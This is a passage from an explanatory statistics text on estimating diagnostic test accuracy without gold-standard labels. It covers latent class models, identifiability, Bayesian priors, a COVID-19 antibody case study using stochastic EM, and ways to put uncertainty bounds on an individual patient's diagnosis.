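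The usual remedy is the better-than-guessing assumption from the previous section, which is needed for only one source. Suppose the home test has a positive J. If its covariance with the AI reader is positive, the AI reader must have a positive J too. If the covariance is negative, the AI reader is worse than chance, but the model can still use it. The assumption is easy to defend for a licensed laboratory test, but harder when the only source available to trust is a new symptom or an untested algorithm.

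Bayesian software needs the same restriction. It usually draws many sets of parameter values from the posterior, and if some draws come from one solution and some from its mirror image, their average describes neither. In the example, equal numbers of each would give an average prevalence of 50%. To avoid this, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, discard every draw in which a test's sensitivity is lower than its false-positive rate.

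### Two tests in two populations

A researcher with only two tests can add a second population instead of a third test. Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that this works if the disease is more common in one population than in the other. Each population supplies three frequencies, for a total of six. If each test is equally accurate in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. If accuracy differs between populations, there are ten. Accuracy often does differ, and a later section deals with that. Adding populations does not help with a single test, because each one adds one frequency and one unknown prevalence.

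This works because a test's positive rate rises with prevalence in proportion to J. Hui and Walter's example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 at a sanatorium in Missouri. The positive rate was 66.2 percentage points higher at the sanatorium on the Mantoux test and 65.8 points higher on the Tine test. These differences give the ratio of the two J values, which is enough to estimate the prevalences when combined with the covariance of the tests in each population. The estimates are 2.7% and 71.7%, a gap of 69.0 points, so J is 66.2/69.0 = 0.96 for Mantoux and 65.8/69.0 = 0.95 for Tine.

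The study that supplied the sanatorium data also provided a partial check by reporting how both tests performed in 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture.

| | Estimated without labels | Among culture-confirmed patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mantoux sensitivity | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Tine sensitivity | 96.9% | 96.7% |

The differences are smaller than the standard errors, which are between 0.6 and 0.9 points. The check covers only sensitivity, and prevalence differs greatly between a school and a sanatorium.

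Hui and Walter suggested that the two populations could be subgroups of one, such as men and women or different age groups. Such subgroups often have similar prevalences, and the method's estimates quickly get worse as the prevalences get closer. Gustafson calculated the typical error for 2,000 people, two fairly good tests and an average prevalence of 30%. With prevalences 10 percentage points apart, the estimate of the average prevalence was typically off by about 12 points. A gap of 20 points roughly halved the error. The method must fail when the prevalences are equal, because otherwise a researcher could learn the tests' accuracy by splitting a single population at random.

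### Weak sources and rare diseases

The three-source solution can be useless in practice even when it technically works. The algebra above used exact frequencies, but covariances estimated from a sample have errors. In the running example, the symptom is the weak source, and its covariances with the home test and the AI reader are both small, at 0.0312. With 200 patients, their standard errors are about 0.014 and 0.016, respectively.

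Suppose chance raises the first covariance by one standard error and lowers the second by one. The formula for the home test divides the first by the second, so J₁² triples to about 1.28 if the prevalence stays at 20%. That makes J₁ about 1.13, which is impossible, since a perfect source scores 1. Errors in the symptom's covariances can therefore distort the estimate for the home test, a much better source.

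The prevalence estimate is even less reliable because it depends on T. With 200 patients, T has a true value of 0.012 and a standard error of about 0.007. If the covariances are held fixed, raising T by one standard error lowers the estimated prevalence from 20% to 12%, and lowering T by the same amount raises it to 36%. In roughly one sample in 20, T is negative and the estimate exceeds 50%.

Rare diseases cause the same problem. If prevalence drops from 20% to 2%, π(1 − π) falls from 0.16 to about 0.02, and every covariance shrinks by a factor of eight. Even with 1,000 patients, the covariance between the symptom and the AI reader is then 0.004 with a standard error of 0.006, so the estimate has the wrong sign about a quarter of the time. Only 20 of the 1,000 patients are ill, and they provide all the information about sensitivity.

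Maximum-likelihood fitting keeps the estimates between 0 and 100%, so a solution outside that range often shows up as a rate of exactly 100%. The wound study's three-test model estimated the sensitivity of PCR and the specificity of culture at 100%. Its third test, Gram stain, had an estimated sensitivity of 96.8% and specificity of 32.9%, which gives a J of 0.30, the same as the symptom's. With 93 specimens and a third test that weak, the 100% estimates are not good evidence that PCR never misses an infection or that culture never gives a false positive.

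### Allowing for shared errors

With three sources, the model needs all seven frequencies to estimate its parameters, so it reproduces the data exactly and leaves nothing to test its assumptions with. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection*, a study of typhoid in Nairobi, used three tests in one population. It justified conditional independence on the grounds that the tests have different targets, although two of the three detect antibodies. If those two tests shared errors, the fit could not have revealed it. Pepe and Janes describe a case where the truth was known, in which 666 people took three hearing tests. The model estimated that 54% had impaired hearing, but the real figure was 42%.

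With a fourth source, there are six more frequencies than unknowns. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, use such extra frequencies to check whether the errors of AI models that label texts are independent. They also weaken the assumption by requiring independent errors only among texts with the same measured features, such as length or difficulty. Models may then fail together on hard texts, as long as the measured features capture what makes those texts hard.

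The spare frequencies can instead be used to estimate the shared errors. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, note that classical methods need at least four tests for this. But four tests form six pairs, and giving each pair one shared-error parameter among the ill and another among the healthy adds 12 unknowns to the original nine. There are then 21 unknowns and only 15 frequencies, so the analyst has to decide in advance which pairs can share errors, or bring in outside information.

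Okkaoglu and colleagues tried to avoid that decision by including shared-error terms for every pair of tests, with priors that pull small terms towards zero. This was generally not feasible in their simulations, even after 400,000 rounds of sampling, so for most scenarios they allowed shared errors only among the ill. They kept every pair in both groups for one scenario with five tests, which has 31 frequencies and 31 unknowns. With 5,000 simulated patients per dataset, only 43% to 59% of those models converged, fewer than with smaller samples. Slow samplers can fail for other reasons, but this is another sign that having as many frequencies as unknowns does little to guarantee that the data can settle the tests' accuracy.

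### What a Bayesian interval means when the data run out

Bayesian inference gives an answer even when the parameters are not identifiable, because the prior fills in what the data don't determine. Suppose the running example had only the home test and the AI reader. With unlimited data, we would find that the home test is positive for 18% of people, the AI reader for 33%, and both for 12.7%. If both sources do better than chance and err independently, what could the prevalence be?

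At one extreme, neither source ever gives a false alarm, and the prevalence is 0.18 × 0.33 / 0.127 = 47%. At the other, neither source ever misses a case, and the same calculation on the negative results gives 11%. Every prevalence between these two also fits the data perfectly. The AI reader's sensitivity could be anything from 71% to 100%, and the home test's anything from 38% to 100%. This is called *partial identification*. The data rule out many values but leave a range, and more patients only help estimate the ends of that range more precisely.

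Someone with two positive results has a probability of disease between 86% and 100% throughout the range, but someone with a negative home test and a positive AI reading could have any probability from 0% to 100%. If neither source misses cases, the negative test rules the disease out, and if neither gives false alarms, the positive reading confirms it.

To show how the posterior distribution behaves in this situation, Gustafson rewrites the parameters as one set that the data determine (here the three frequencies) and another that they do not. As the number of patients grows, the posterior for the first set converges to the true values. Given the first set, the posterior for the second is identical to its prior, however large the sample. The frequencies still limit which values the second set can take, but within those limits its posterior depends on the prior.

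A credible interval for an unidentified parameter has a minimum width, however large the sample. Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010), in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, give an example from planning a survey of *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm, in a refugee population. Earlier work put the prevalence between 52% and 91%, and the planners wanted a 95% interval 10 percentage points wide. With two tests, a blood test and microscopy, no sample size was enough, and the narrowest interval they could expect was about 30 points wide. With a third independent test of moderate accuracy, they would need 5,660 people. The standard formula, which treats tests as perfect, gives a sample size of at most 384.

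A third test of high quality can greatly reduce the required sample, even when two tests would be enough with more people. In another of Dendukuri and colleagues' scenarios, with a fairly rare disease and two tests of moderate accuracy, it cut the sample from 3,368 people to 222. When the first two tests were already very good, adding a moderate one made almost no difference (132 people against 133). These reductions assume that the tests' errors are independent. If two of the three tests have correlated errors, the model is again non-identifiable, and the sample required to estimate a new test's sensitivity rose to about 10,000 or beyond any practical size.

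Such an interval can contain the truth much more or less often than its stated probability. Gustafson simulated 200 datasets of 2,000 people each, with two tests and one population, and gave every sensitivity and specificity the same prior, centred near 82%. In one scenario the true values ranged from 75% to 90%, and the 80% intervals for prevalence contained the truth every time. In another, one test had a specificity of only 65%, and the intervals contained the truth 4% of the time. With a prior centred near 91%, coverage in the second scenario rose to 91%. Splitting the population in two, as Hui and Walter propose, helped little when the prevalences were 7 points apart. Coverage in the second scenario was then 6% with the first prior and 23% with a flat prior.

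When Gustafson drew new true values for each dataset from the same prior used in the analysis, the 80% intervals contained the truth 77% to 82% of the time, whether or not the model was identifiable. The 80% coverage rate is therefore an average over possible situations, weighted by their prior probability.

Gustafson does not rule out non-identifiable models. With a rough but sensible prior, the non-identifiable model with two tests and one population estimated prevalence with a typical error of 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points in the first scenario. The identifiable Hui–Walter design, with prevalences 10 points apart, had a typical error of 12 points. At 2,000 people, the quality of the prior mattered more than identifiability.

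An analyst who does not trust any prior can report the range itself. Egami and Shin describe work by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) that does this for panels of language models. The method allows any pattern of shared errors and uses external limits on each model's accuracy to bound how common a label is.

More often, researchers ask experts for the missing information. Wu, Deloria-Knoll and Zeger (2015), in *Nested Partially-Latent Class Models for Dependent Binary Data; Estimating Disease Etiology*, studied which germs cause childhood pneumonia. Doctors can rarely sample a child's lung, so the study relied on nose and throat swabs. Swabs from healthy children showed how often each germ turns up without causing pneumonia, which fixed the false-positive rates. The data did not fully determine the true-positive rates, so Wu and colleagues asked pneumonia experts for the lowest and highest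 plausible value of each and built the priors from those ranges.

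## A Bayesian network for COVID-19 antibody testing, step by step

Experts supplied the missing information in the pneumonia study, but it can also come from published research. In 2020, Donnat and colleagues used published accuracy figures to help interpret home antibody tests for COVID-19, which look for antibodies left by an infection. Nobody had a certain record of who had been infected, the tests' accuracy outside the laboratory was uncertain, and doctors were still learning which symptoms the disease caused. The researchers aimed to give each person a diagnosis with bounds that reflected these uncertainties.

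The data came from COV-CLEAR, a UK study that followed adults' immunity over time. Donnat and colleagues used the 117 healthcare workers who had both taken a test and answered a questionnaire. Participants read their own tests and reported a positive result if the strip showed the control band and either IgM or IgG antibodies. The questionnaire covered 14 symptoms, such as fever, cough and a runny nose, and two risk factors: household size and the share of the household with a suspected or confirmed history of COVID-19. The researchers preferred participants to answer it before they knew their test result. Someone who has just seen a positive result may remember a cough they would otherwise have forgotten, and then the errors in the two sources would no longer be independent.

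### The model

The model describes how each participant's data arise, starting from whether the person has been infected.

- **Infection.** The probability of infection, π, depends on the risk factors through a logistic regression. The log of the odds π / (1 − π) is a weighted sum of the risk factors plus random noise.
- **Test result.** The test is positive with probability *x* (the sensitivity) in infected people and *y* (one minus the specificity) in everyone else.
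- **Symptomatic or not.** An infected person develops symptoms with probability *p₁*. An uninfected person has symptoms with probability *p₀*, because of some other illness.
- **Individual symptoms.** Among symptomatic people, each symptom has one probability for the infected and another for the uninfected. People who are not symptomatic have none of the 14.

The separate step for being symptomatic matters most for people who never felt ill. Suppose 60% of infected people and 30% of uninfected people develop symptoms, and each of the 14 symptoms appears in 50% of the symptomatic infected and 30% of the symptomatic uninfected. A model that treated the 14 symptoms as independent given infection status would count each absent symptom as separate evidence, dividing the odds of infection by about 39 in total. In Donnat and colleagues' model, having no symptoms counts once, as 0.4 / 0.7, which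 divides the odds by only 1.75.

The multiplication in the first section then gives each participant's odds. The example below uses the same invented symptom rates for a person whose risk factors give a 30% probability of infection. This person has seven of the 14 symptoms and a negative result from a test with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| Evidence | Factor | Odds so far | Probability of infection |
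|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | | 0.43 | 30% |
| Negative test | 0.32 | 0.14 | 12% |
| Symptomatic | 2 | 0.27 | 21% |
| Seven symptoms present, seven absent | 3.4 | 0.92 | 48% |

### Priors in place of fixed error rates

Other COVID-19 tools from the same period used rates specified in advance. *A Bayesian method for synthesizing multiple diagnostic outcomes of COVID-19 tests* combines conflicting test results using each test's sensitivity and specificity. *Methods for detecting probable COVID-19 cases from large-scale survey data* uses a Bayesian network to compare COVID-19, flu and the common cold, with symptom rates taken from earlier studies.

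Such calculations can produce very confident answers. *Computing SARS-CoV-2 Infection Risk From Symptoms, Imaging, and Test Data* describes a hypothetical patient with fever, dry cough, shortness of breath and loss of smell, in an area where 11.1% of people have the disease. Its network put the patient's probability of COVID-19 at 99.8% before testing and 97.7% after a negative PCR test, a negative antibody test and a clear chest X-ray. A patient with only fever and dry cough ended at 12.3% after the same three results. The two extra symptoms had multiplied the odds by more than 100 before testing, so even a moderate error in their assumed rates would greatly affect the result.

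Donnat and colleagues instead give every error rate a prior and update it with the data. The priors are *Beta distributions*, which cover the values from 0 to 1 and have two parameters, *a* and *b*. Where published estimates exist, as for the test, the researchers choose *a* and *b* so that the prior has the same mean and standard deviation as the estimates. For example, a sensitivity of 70% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points corresponds to Beta(14, 6). When the algorithm updates the sensitivity, this prior has the same effect as data from 18 additional infected people, 13 of whom tested positive.

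They used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for the symptoms, reasoning that the course of the disease was still unknown. Statisticians call this prior uninformative because it carries only as much weight as one observation. But it isn't flat, and it puts about 41% of its probability on rates below 10% or above 90%.

The test's prior, which is based on its published accuracy, is also the only part of the model that determines which group is infected. Without it, the model could swap the labels "infected" and "uninfected" and fit the data equally well, as in the mirror-image solutions of the previous section, because the symptom priors are the same for both groups and the prior for the risk factors' weights is centred on zero.

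The network is called hierarchical because the participants' results depend on the error rates, which depend on their priors. In this network, *a* and *b* are fixed in advance. Gelman and Carpenter, who analysed COVID-19 antibody surveys in the same year, used a model with another level. It lets a test's sensitivity and specificity vary between experiments and estimates how much they vary.

Including the variation between studies can make a prior much wider. Suppose three validation studies, each with 300 infected people, find sensitivities of 70%, 80% and 90%. Pooling them gives 80% with a standard error of 1.3 points, and a prior matched to the pooled figure would put almost all its probability close to 80%. But the studies differ by far more than chance can explain, so in a fourth group of people the sensitivity could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

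Specificity matters most when a disease is rare. If 1.5% of people test positive and the sensitivity is 80%, a specificity of 99.5% implies that about 1.3% have been infected, while 98.5% implies that nobody has. The blog post *ok heres a hierarchical bayesian analysis for the santa clara study* (2020) applies the extended model to a disputed antibody survey of people living around Stanford University. The intervals were too wide to show whether the survey's claims were right.

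### Drawing each diagnosis at random

To fit the model, Donnat and colleagues use *stochastic expectation-maximisation*, which replaces EM's fractional counts with random draws. Each round has three steps:

1. Use the current error rates to compute every participant's odds of infection, as in the table above.
2. Draw one diagnosis for each participant at random, with that probability. The person at 48% counts as infected in about 48 rounds out of 100, and as uninfected in the others.
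3. Treat the drawn diagnoses as true, and re-estimate the rates by counting, with the prior's imaginary people added.

For the sensitivity, the third step is

new *x* = (drawn as infected and test positive + *a* − 1) / (drawn as infected + *a* + *b* − 2)

Suppose one round draws 40 people as infected, 30 of whom tested positive. With the Beta(14, 6) prior, the new sensitivity estimate is 43/58, or 74%. If the next round draws 44 people as infected, again with 30 positive tests, the estimate falls to 43/62, or 69%. The estimate keeps fluctuating like this for as long as the algorithm runs.

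Under the uninformative prior, the formula can give an impossible rate. If 24 people count as infected and symptomatic, and all 24 have a fever, the estimated fever rate is 23.5/23, or 102%. In such cases Donnat and colleagues use the mean of the updated Beta distribution instead of its peak. The mean here is 24.5/25, or 98%.

One reason they give for the random draw is that it works even when the average over the hidden diagnoses is too hard to compute, so analysts can use more complicated models. Their own model doesn't need this, because each diagnosis has only two possible values and ordinary EM can average over them exactly. A more relevant benefit here is that the draw keeps the algorithm from getting stuck at the first point where the likelihood is flat, which may be a local maximum or a *saddle point*, from which the likelihood rises in some directions and falls in others. *EM Methods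 for Finite Mixtures* (Celeux, 2018) describes this as the main appeal of stochastic EM for models of this family, where the averaging step is usually simple.

With the eight patients in the EM section, EM got stuck when it started from source B's results because it then estimated that B was never wrong. Random draws alone would not have helped. Under that estimate, every patient's probability is 0 or 1, so every draw returns B's results again. Nielsen, in *The stochastic EM algorithm* (2000), calls such points absorbing states and warns that they can badly bias the estimates.

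A prior keeps the algorithm from getting stuck. If we add one imaginary correct result and one imaginary wrong one to each count, the first estimate of B's sensitivity is 80% instead of 100%. Patient 5, whom only B flagged, then has a 71% probability of being ill, and patient 4, whom only A flagged, has a 17% probability. Either patient's drawn diagnosis can now differ from B's result.

Donnat and colleagues also chose stochastic EM because ordinary EM can be slow. EM takes longer when more of the information is missing. In two examples that Celeux describes, it finished in five rounds when little was missing and had not finished after 200 when a lot was. Nielsen expects missing information to slow stochastic EM too, although in applications stochastic EM seems to get near the maximum quickly. *On Stochastic Versions of the EM Algorithm*, which Donnat and colleagues cite for these advantages,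 found stochastic EM almost always preferable to EM, but only for some particular mixture models.

### Does every round improve the fit?

In their appendix, Donnat and colleagues write that "each iteration increases the posterior distribution of the parameters". This is true of ordinary EM with priors but, according to the stochastic EM literature, not of the stochastic version they used.

Ordinary EM can't lower the posterior because it averages exactly over the hidden diagnoses. This average gives a lower bound on the log posterior that touches it at the current parameter values, so moving to the bound's highest point can't lower the posterior. With one random draw per patient, the algorithm maximises a noisy estimate of the bound, and the parameter values it chooses may have a lower posterior than the current ones. Celeux states that every round of stochastic EM has a non-zero chance of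 lowering the likelihood, and Nielsen expects an increase only on average. *Network Inference from Co-Occurrences* includes a simulated example in which EM with too few random draws failed to raise the likelihood steadily.

The weaker claim in the main text, that every round maximises the likelihood of the completed data, is correct and comes from Nielsen. This likelihood is calculated as if the drawn diagnoses were true, and the next round draws different ones.

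If the appendix were right, stochastic EM would lose its main advantage, the ability to leave a local maximum, because the likelihood could never decrease. The mistake has little effect on the estimates, but it affects when to stop the algorithm. Donnat and colleagues describe running it until the parameters converge, up to a maximum number of steps. But the estimates keep moving instead of converging to a single point. According to Nielsen, they settle into a stable distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate.

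The usual practice is to discard the early rounds and average the later ones, or to keep the round with the highest likelihood. Celeux finds that the two perform similarly. *Robust Deep Mixture Models* (2026) gives the same advice and adds that the class labels must be aligned before averaging, because they can switch between draws.

Nielsen calculated that if half of the information is missing, the draws make the variance of a single-round estimate about a third higher than that of the maximum-likelihood estimate. Averaging the last ten rounds reduces the excess to about 9%. If a quarter is missing, the excess is 20% for a single round and 3% for the ten-round average. With one draw per patient in each round, the excess is always below 50%.

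The movement can also help the analyst notice when the data can't determine a parameter, because Nielsen expects the estimates of such a parameter to wander like a random walk. Ordinary EM would stop at some value and return it, as it did for the two tests in the foot-wound study. The informative priors on sensitivity and specificity in Donnat and colleagues' model limit this wandering, which makes the problem harder to notice.

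The update for the risk factors' weights has a separate problem. The model implies a logistic regression on the drawn diagnoses, but the paper's formula minimises the squared difference between each diagnosis and its predicted probability. The two methods have different best values, so even with exact averages, this step would not be certain to raise the posterior.

### Tests on simulated participants

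Since nobody knew who had been infected, Donnat and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data. They generated participants from the model, with 14 symptoms, two risk factors and randomly chosen parameters, and varied the test's sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 99%. They then compared the inferred diagnoses with the simulated truth.

With 300 participants and a test that was 70% sensitive and 70% specific, the method was right 86.6% of the time (±2.5), about 16 percentage points more often than the test alone. A better test left less room for improvement. This table shows the average gain over the test alone, in percentage points:

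| Test sensitivity | Specificity 70% | Specificity 80% | Specificity 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16.2 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| 80% | 12.3 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| 93% | 8.5 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 8.7 | 5.7 | 2.0 |

At a specificity of 99%, the average gain was still 5.6 points for a test with 70% sensitivity, but 0.03 points at 93% sensitivity and 0.01 at 99%. The 0.03-point gain has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the test alone must have done better than the combination in some of the simulated datasets. Donnat and colleagues describe the gain as always positive, which can only be true of the averages.

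They also compared stochastic EM with three other methods. With a test that was 80% sensitive and 80% specific, its accuracy was higher by up to:

- 4 points over an EM whose priors came from the data and then stayed fixed
- 8 points over an EM with uninformative priors that also stayed fixed
- 9 points over a logistic regression trained to predict the test result from the symptoms and risk factors

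These comparisons support learning the error rates instead of fixing them. They don't show that the random draws help, because none of the three methods is ordinary EM with learned error rates, as in the Dawid–Skene model. The logistic regression is also a weak competitor because it uses the test results only as training labels, so a participant's own result doesn't affect their prediction.

The method's accuracy changed little as the number of participants rose from 100 to 1,000, or when the simulation added more noise to the infection odds. With 300 participants, the estimated parameters were typically within a few percent of their true values. The algorithm needed fewer rounds when the test was accurate, as expected if hidden information slows it down.

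All these results come from data that satisfy the model's assumptions exactly. The most important assumption is that the 14 symptoms are independent among symptomatic people with the same true state. With the invented rates from earlier, each symptom appears in 50% of the infected and 30% of the uninfected, so a single symptom is a poor source. But if the 14 are independent, the rule "infected if six or more are present" has a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 78%, which is better than the test with 70% for both.

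Suppose instead that the symptoms form two groups of seven, and that a person who has one symptom in a group always has the other six. The questionnaire then provides only as much information as two symptoms would. If half of the symptomatic people were infected, even the best rule would be right only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under independence. Real symptoms fall between these extremes, and the simulations covered only the more favourable case, independence.

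### The 117 healthcare workers

In the real data, 35.8% of the tests were positive, or about 42 people. This share includes false positives and leaves out infections the test missed, so it is not an estimate of how many people had been infected. If the specificity was 99% and the sensitivity 93%, the true share would be (0.358 − 0.01) / (0.93 − 0.01), or about 38%. With a sensitivity of 70%, the lowest figure Donnat and colleagues quote, it would be about 50%. The main text gives the uncorrected share without a corrected one beside it.

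Plots for individual participants show the distribution of the diagnosis before and after including the test result. The main text discusses two people with negative tests. One of them, Subject 111, had no symptoms and few risk factors. The model's prediction matched the test, and including the result narrowed the interval, as expected when the sources agree.

Subject 108 reported a dry cough, shortness of breath and fever, and had taken the test less than ten days after falling ill. According to the main text, the model did not reclassify the subject, but the wide interval flagged the result as a possible false negative. According to the appendix, however, the model did reclassify subject 108, along with a second participant. The figure's heading, "Positive questionnaire infirms negative test", fits the appendix better.

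The disagreement matters because subject 108 is the paper's main example of how the method could help a patient. The model either left the diagnosis negative and gave a warning that could prompt a second test, or used questionnaire answers to overrule the test. The second participant, subject 92, had fewer symptoms and no shortness of breath, but lived with two people who had both fallen ill.

No one could check either case, or any of the other 115, because there was no later laboratory test or other certain record to compare the diagnoses with. The field results show that the method gives plausible answers on real data, but they can't show that its diagnoses were more accurate than the home test's or that its intervals were the right width.

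The model also estimated how often each symptom occurs in the two groups. Among symptomatic participants, fever was more common in those it estimated to be infected, while a cough with sputum seemed unrelated to COVID-19. These estimates are partly circular, because the model used the same symptoms to infer who was infected. A fever raises a person's estimated probability of infection, which raises the estimated fever rate among the infected. The test results limit this feedback, but there is only one test per person, compared with 14 symptoms.

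The imbalance makes it unclear what the model's hidden category represents. If another respiratory virus was circulating among these healthcare workers, its symptoms would also tend to appear together. The model has no category for such a virus and assumes that symptoms are independent in uninfected people, so it could put some people with that virus in the infected group, unless the test results and the test's prior were strong enough to prevent it. The network with separate categories for COVID-19, flu and colds avoids this problem, but it requires the symptom rates for each illness in advance.

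The model also assumes that the test is equally sensitive in infected people with and without symptoms. That conflicts with the 70% figure, which applies specifically to people without symptoms. Donnat and colleagues deal with this by comparing separate accuracy estimates for people without symptoms and for different times since symptoms began, which a later section covers. (They also extend the algorithm to people whose test result is missing.)

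Another COVID-19 study estimated the correlations between symptoms directly. In *Combining rapid antigen testing and syndromic surveillance improves community-based COVID-19 detection*, community teams in a low-income country recorded 14 symptoms and took swabs for a rapid antigen test and for PCR. The model also estimated the effects of age and gender. Its training cases were identified by PCR, an independent standard that the COV-CLEAR participants lacked.

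Donnat and colleagues published their paper in December 2020 in the proceedings of a machine-learning workshop on health. At the time, they were extending the model to interactions between inputs and to inputs that are measurements instead of yes/no answers. No later study appears to have built on the model or checked its diagnoses against a laboratory reference.

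## From a fitted model to a bound on one patient's diagnosis

Donnat and colleagues aim to give each participant a diagnosis "with confidence bounds", and they also refer to confidence scores, confidence intervals and credible intervals. Researchers use "confidence" for at least three quantities, and a patient who mistakes one for another can be badly misled.

### Three things called confidence

One is the probability of disease, calculated with the error rates fixed at their estimates. For the example patient, who has a symptom, a negative home test and a positive AI reading, it is 40%. Even if the estimated error rates were exactly right, the probability would still be 40%, because about four in ten people with these results are ill, and only new evidence can show whether this patient is one of them.

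The *credible interval* around that probability measures how uncertain the probability itself is. The 40% depends on error rates that are only roughly known, and each plausible set of rates gives this patient a different probability. A 95% credible interval covers the middle 95% of those probabilities. It can be very narrow around 40%, which means the probability is well established but the diagnosis is still very uncertain. Donnat and colleagues describe their interval as coming from the posterior distribution of the diagnosis, but a yes/no diagnosis has only two possible values, so the interval has to be around its probability.

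Finally, a *prediction set* is a list of diagnoses meant to contain the right one at a stated rate, such as for 90% of patients. A simple way to build one is to add diagnoses in order of probability until their total reaches 90%. The example patient has a 60% probability of being healthy, which is not enough, so the set has to be "ill or healthy". A patient with a 3% probability of disease gets the set "healthy". The 90% is a rate over many patients and may not hold for any particular one. (Conformal prediction, which a later section covers, uses labelled cases to build sets that keep to the stated rate.)

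### From an uncertain sensitivity to an interval

Suppose every rate in the running example is known except the home test's sensitivity, *s*. The patient's odds of disease are then

0.25 × (1 − s) / 0.95 × 2 × 4.25 = 2.24 × (1 − s)

Suppose also that the uncertainty about *s* follows the Beta(14, 6) distribution from the previous section, with a mean of 70%. Its middle 95% runs from 49% to 87%. At the lower end of that range the patient's odds are 1.15, a probability of 53%, and at the upper end they are 0.28, or 22%. The probability falls as *s* rises because a negative result from a more sensitive test is stronger evidence against the condition.

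| Knowledge of the test's sensitivity | 95% interval for the sensitivity | 95% interval for the patient's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 70% | none | none (40%) |
| Beta(140, 60) | 63% to 76% | 35% to 45% |
| Beta(14, 6) | 49% to 87% | 22% to 53% |

Beta(140, 60) corresponds to ten times as much evidence as Beta(14, 6), and its interval is about a third as wide. The width also depends on the patient. A patient who is positive on all three sources has an interval of 95% to 97% under Beta(14, 6), because a positive result is strong evidence at any plausible sensitivity.

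If only one rate is uncertain, the analyst only needs to calculate the patient's probability at the two ends of that rate's range. If several rates are uncertain, the analyst draws many complete sets of rates, calculates the patient's probability for each set, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the bounds. Both methods depend on knowing how uncertain the rates are, which is hard to determine.

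### Standard errors after EM

EM returns one best value for each rate and, by default, no estimate of its uncertainty, as *Investigation of Parameter Uncertainty in Clustering Using a Gaussian Mixture Model* (2015) points out. Three common methods estimate that uncertainty.

**Observed information.** This method measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. If the log-likelihood falls steeply on either side of the best estimate, values a short distance away fit the data much worse. The *observed information* is this curvature with its sign reversed. For a single parameter, the standard error is one over the square root of the observed information. For several parameters, the observed information is a matrix, and the analyst inverts it to get the estimates' variances and covariances.

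When the true states are hidden, the curvature is awkward to calculate directly. Louis's identity from 1982, which *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) sets out, gets it from quantities that would be simple if the true states were known:

observed information = average complete-data information − variance of the complete-data score

"Complete-data" means calculated as if the patients' true states were known, and the score is the slope of the log-likelihood. The average and the variance are both taken over the possible true states, given the results. The variance is the information lost by not knowing who is ill.

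For the sensitivity of one test, with the other rates known, the subtraction simplifies. A patient with probability μ of being ill adds μ to EM's count of ill patients but only μ² to the information about the sensitivity. The example patient adds 0.4 to the count and 0.16 to the information. Over all possible combinations of results in the running example, the home test's sensitivity has a standard error of 10.9 percentage points with 200 patients, compared with 7.2 points if we knew who was ill. Matching the spread of Beta(14, 6) takes about 240 patients without labels, and matching Beta(140, 60) takes about 2,270.

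*An overview of latent Markov models for longitudinal categorical data* (2010) describes a shortcut that uses the slope of the log-likelihood, which the E-step already supplies. Software can shift each parameter slightly and measure how much the slope changes. It can also use the resulting matrix to check identifiability near the estimate. If the matrix cannot be inverted, the log-likelihood is flat in some direction, as it was for the two tests on infected foot wounds.

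The method assumes that the likelihood is roughly bell-shaped around its peak, which for models with hidden classes requires a large sample. It also fails when an estimate is at the edge of its range. In the earlier example with eight patients, EM estimated 100% sensitivity and specificity for source A, so the likelihood cannot fall on both sides of either estimate.

**The bootstrap.** Here the analyst repeats the whole analysis on artificial datasets. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) gives the steps for a parametric version:

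1. Fit the model with EM.
2. Simulate a new dataset of the same size from the fitted model.
3. Run EM on the simulated data and record the new estimates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and calculate the spread of the estimates.

Another version replaces step 2 with drawing patients at random, with replacement, from the real data. *A parametric mixture cure rate model with competing risks* (2026) uses the bootstrap alongside the information-based errors because the bootstrap captures the variability of the whole estimation process, including the estimated class probabilities. The analyst has to check for refits that converge with "ill" and "healthy" swapped. The parametric version also carries over any mistake in the original fit. If EM estimates source A's error rate as zero, A never errs in the simulated data either.

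**Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC)** draws sets of parameter values from their posterior distribution, with each draw depending on the one before. One form of MCMC, like stochastic EM, draws a diagnosis for every patient, but it then draws the rates at random too, whereas stochastic EM sets them to their best values. In the previous section's example, where stochastic EM set the sensitivity to 74%, MCMC would draw it from Beta(44, 16), which combines the prior with that round's 30 positive and 10 negative tests. The drawn value would usually be between about 62% and 84%.

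The rates in stochastic EM also fluctuate from round to round, but an interval based on these fluctuations would be too narrow. By Nielsen's calculation, when half of the information is missing, the variance of the fluctuations is a third of the estimate's variance, so the interval would have about 58% of the proper width.

*Progression to the mean* (Sadatsafavi and Riley, 2026) tested such intervals on simulated data for models that predict an outcome from a patient's characteristics. Across several priors, the 95% intervals contained the target probability between 92% and 95.5% of the time, and a normal approximation did nearly as well as MCMC. But these models learned from outcome labels. When a simulated model was wrong, the target was the probability given by the best possible version of that model, not the patient's true probability. The coverage figures therefore show that the intervals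 account for limited data, but not that they account for a wrong model.

### Does a decision need the interval?

Some statisticians think that an interval around one person's risk has little use. The argument comes from decision theory, and Sadatsafavi and Riley give a version of it. Suppose treating an ill patient brings a benefit of 7 and treating a healthy one does a harm of 3, on whatever scale suits. At probability *p*, the expected gain from treating is

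7p − 3(1 − p) = 10p − 3

which is positive when *p* is above 30%. If *p* is uncertain, the expected gain depends only on its average, because the formula is a straight line. The example patient has an expected gain of about 1 whether the interval is 35% to 45% or 22% to 53%. The doctor should treat in both cases.

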